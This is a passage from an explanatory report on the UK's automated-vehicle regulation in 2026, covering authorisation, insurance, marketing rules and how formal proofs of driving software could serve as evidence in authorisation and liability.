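Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. In June 2026 the provisions on authorisation, sanctions, disclosure and the immunity of the user-in-charge were not in force. The consultation on the draft principles has closed, but techUK reports that Parliament must still approve the final statement. The government also has to consult on the wider regulations. That consultation was still awaited in late September, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and techUK expects it around the turn of the year.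 The government plans to complete the framework in the second half of 2027.

Regulations on permits for automated passenger services were due to take effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. In September, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London with a safety driver behind the wheel. The law firm Anthony Gold doubts that the 2018 insurance rules cover these cars, because a person has to monitor them. Someone injured by one may therefore have to prove negligence.

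From 7 January 2027, it will be an offence to market a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has authorised the car, as Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) explains. No car can be authorised until Parliament approves the principles, so it seems that for some months nobody will be able to lawfully use either word to sell a car in Britain.

### What a proof could contribute as evidence

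For the same reason, no British official has yet been able to rely on a proof when authorising a car under the Act. The Department for Transport lists simulation, track tests and road tests as evidence for authorisation. The list does not include formal proof, but it is not exhaustive.

A proof would fit well into a safety case. A company might claim that its car never hits the vehicle ahead in its lane, offer a proof for the planning software, and support each assumption with other evidence, such as brake tests and measurements of sensor error. The regulator could concentrate on the assumptions. Without the proof, it would also have to ask whether the tests had missed some combination of speeds and distances.

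In a negligence case, the same documents could help show that the company took reasonable care. They would be most useful with a log from a runtime monitor, which could show whether the proof's assumptions held in the seconds before the crash. If the car ahead braked harder than the proof assumed, the court would have to decide whether the assumption was reasonable. If every assumption held and the car still caused harm, that would suggest the rule was badly chosen, which may also be the company's fault.

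A proof would be a weaker defence against sanctions for a traffic infraction, because the infraction alone is enough to justify them. It might still persuade the Secretary of State, who can choose whether to act, that the event was isolated. Under the new EU directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. An injured person could therefore obtain the list of the proof's assumptions and look for a false one.

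The British disclosure offences give companies another reason to check those assumptions. Suppose a company submits a proof that assumes a car brakes at 8 m/s², while its own tests show that cars with worn tyres brake at only 5 m/s². Even if the proof is correct, the company may be committing a crime if it presents the proof as evidence of how safely those cars will drive and leaves out the test results.
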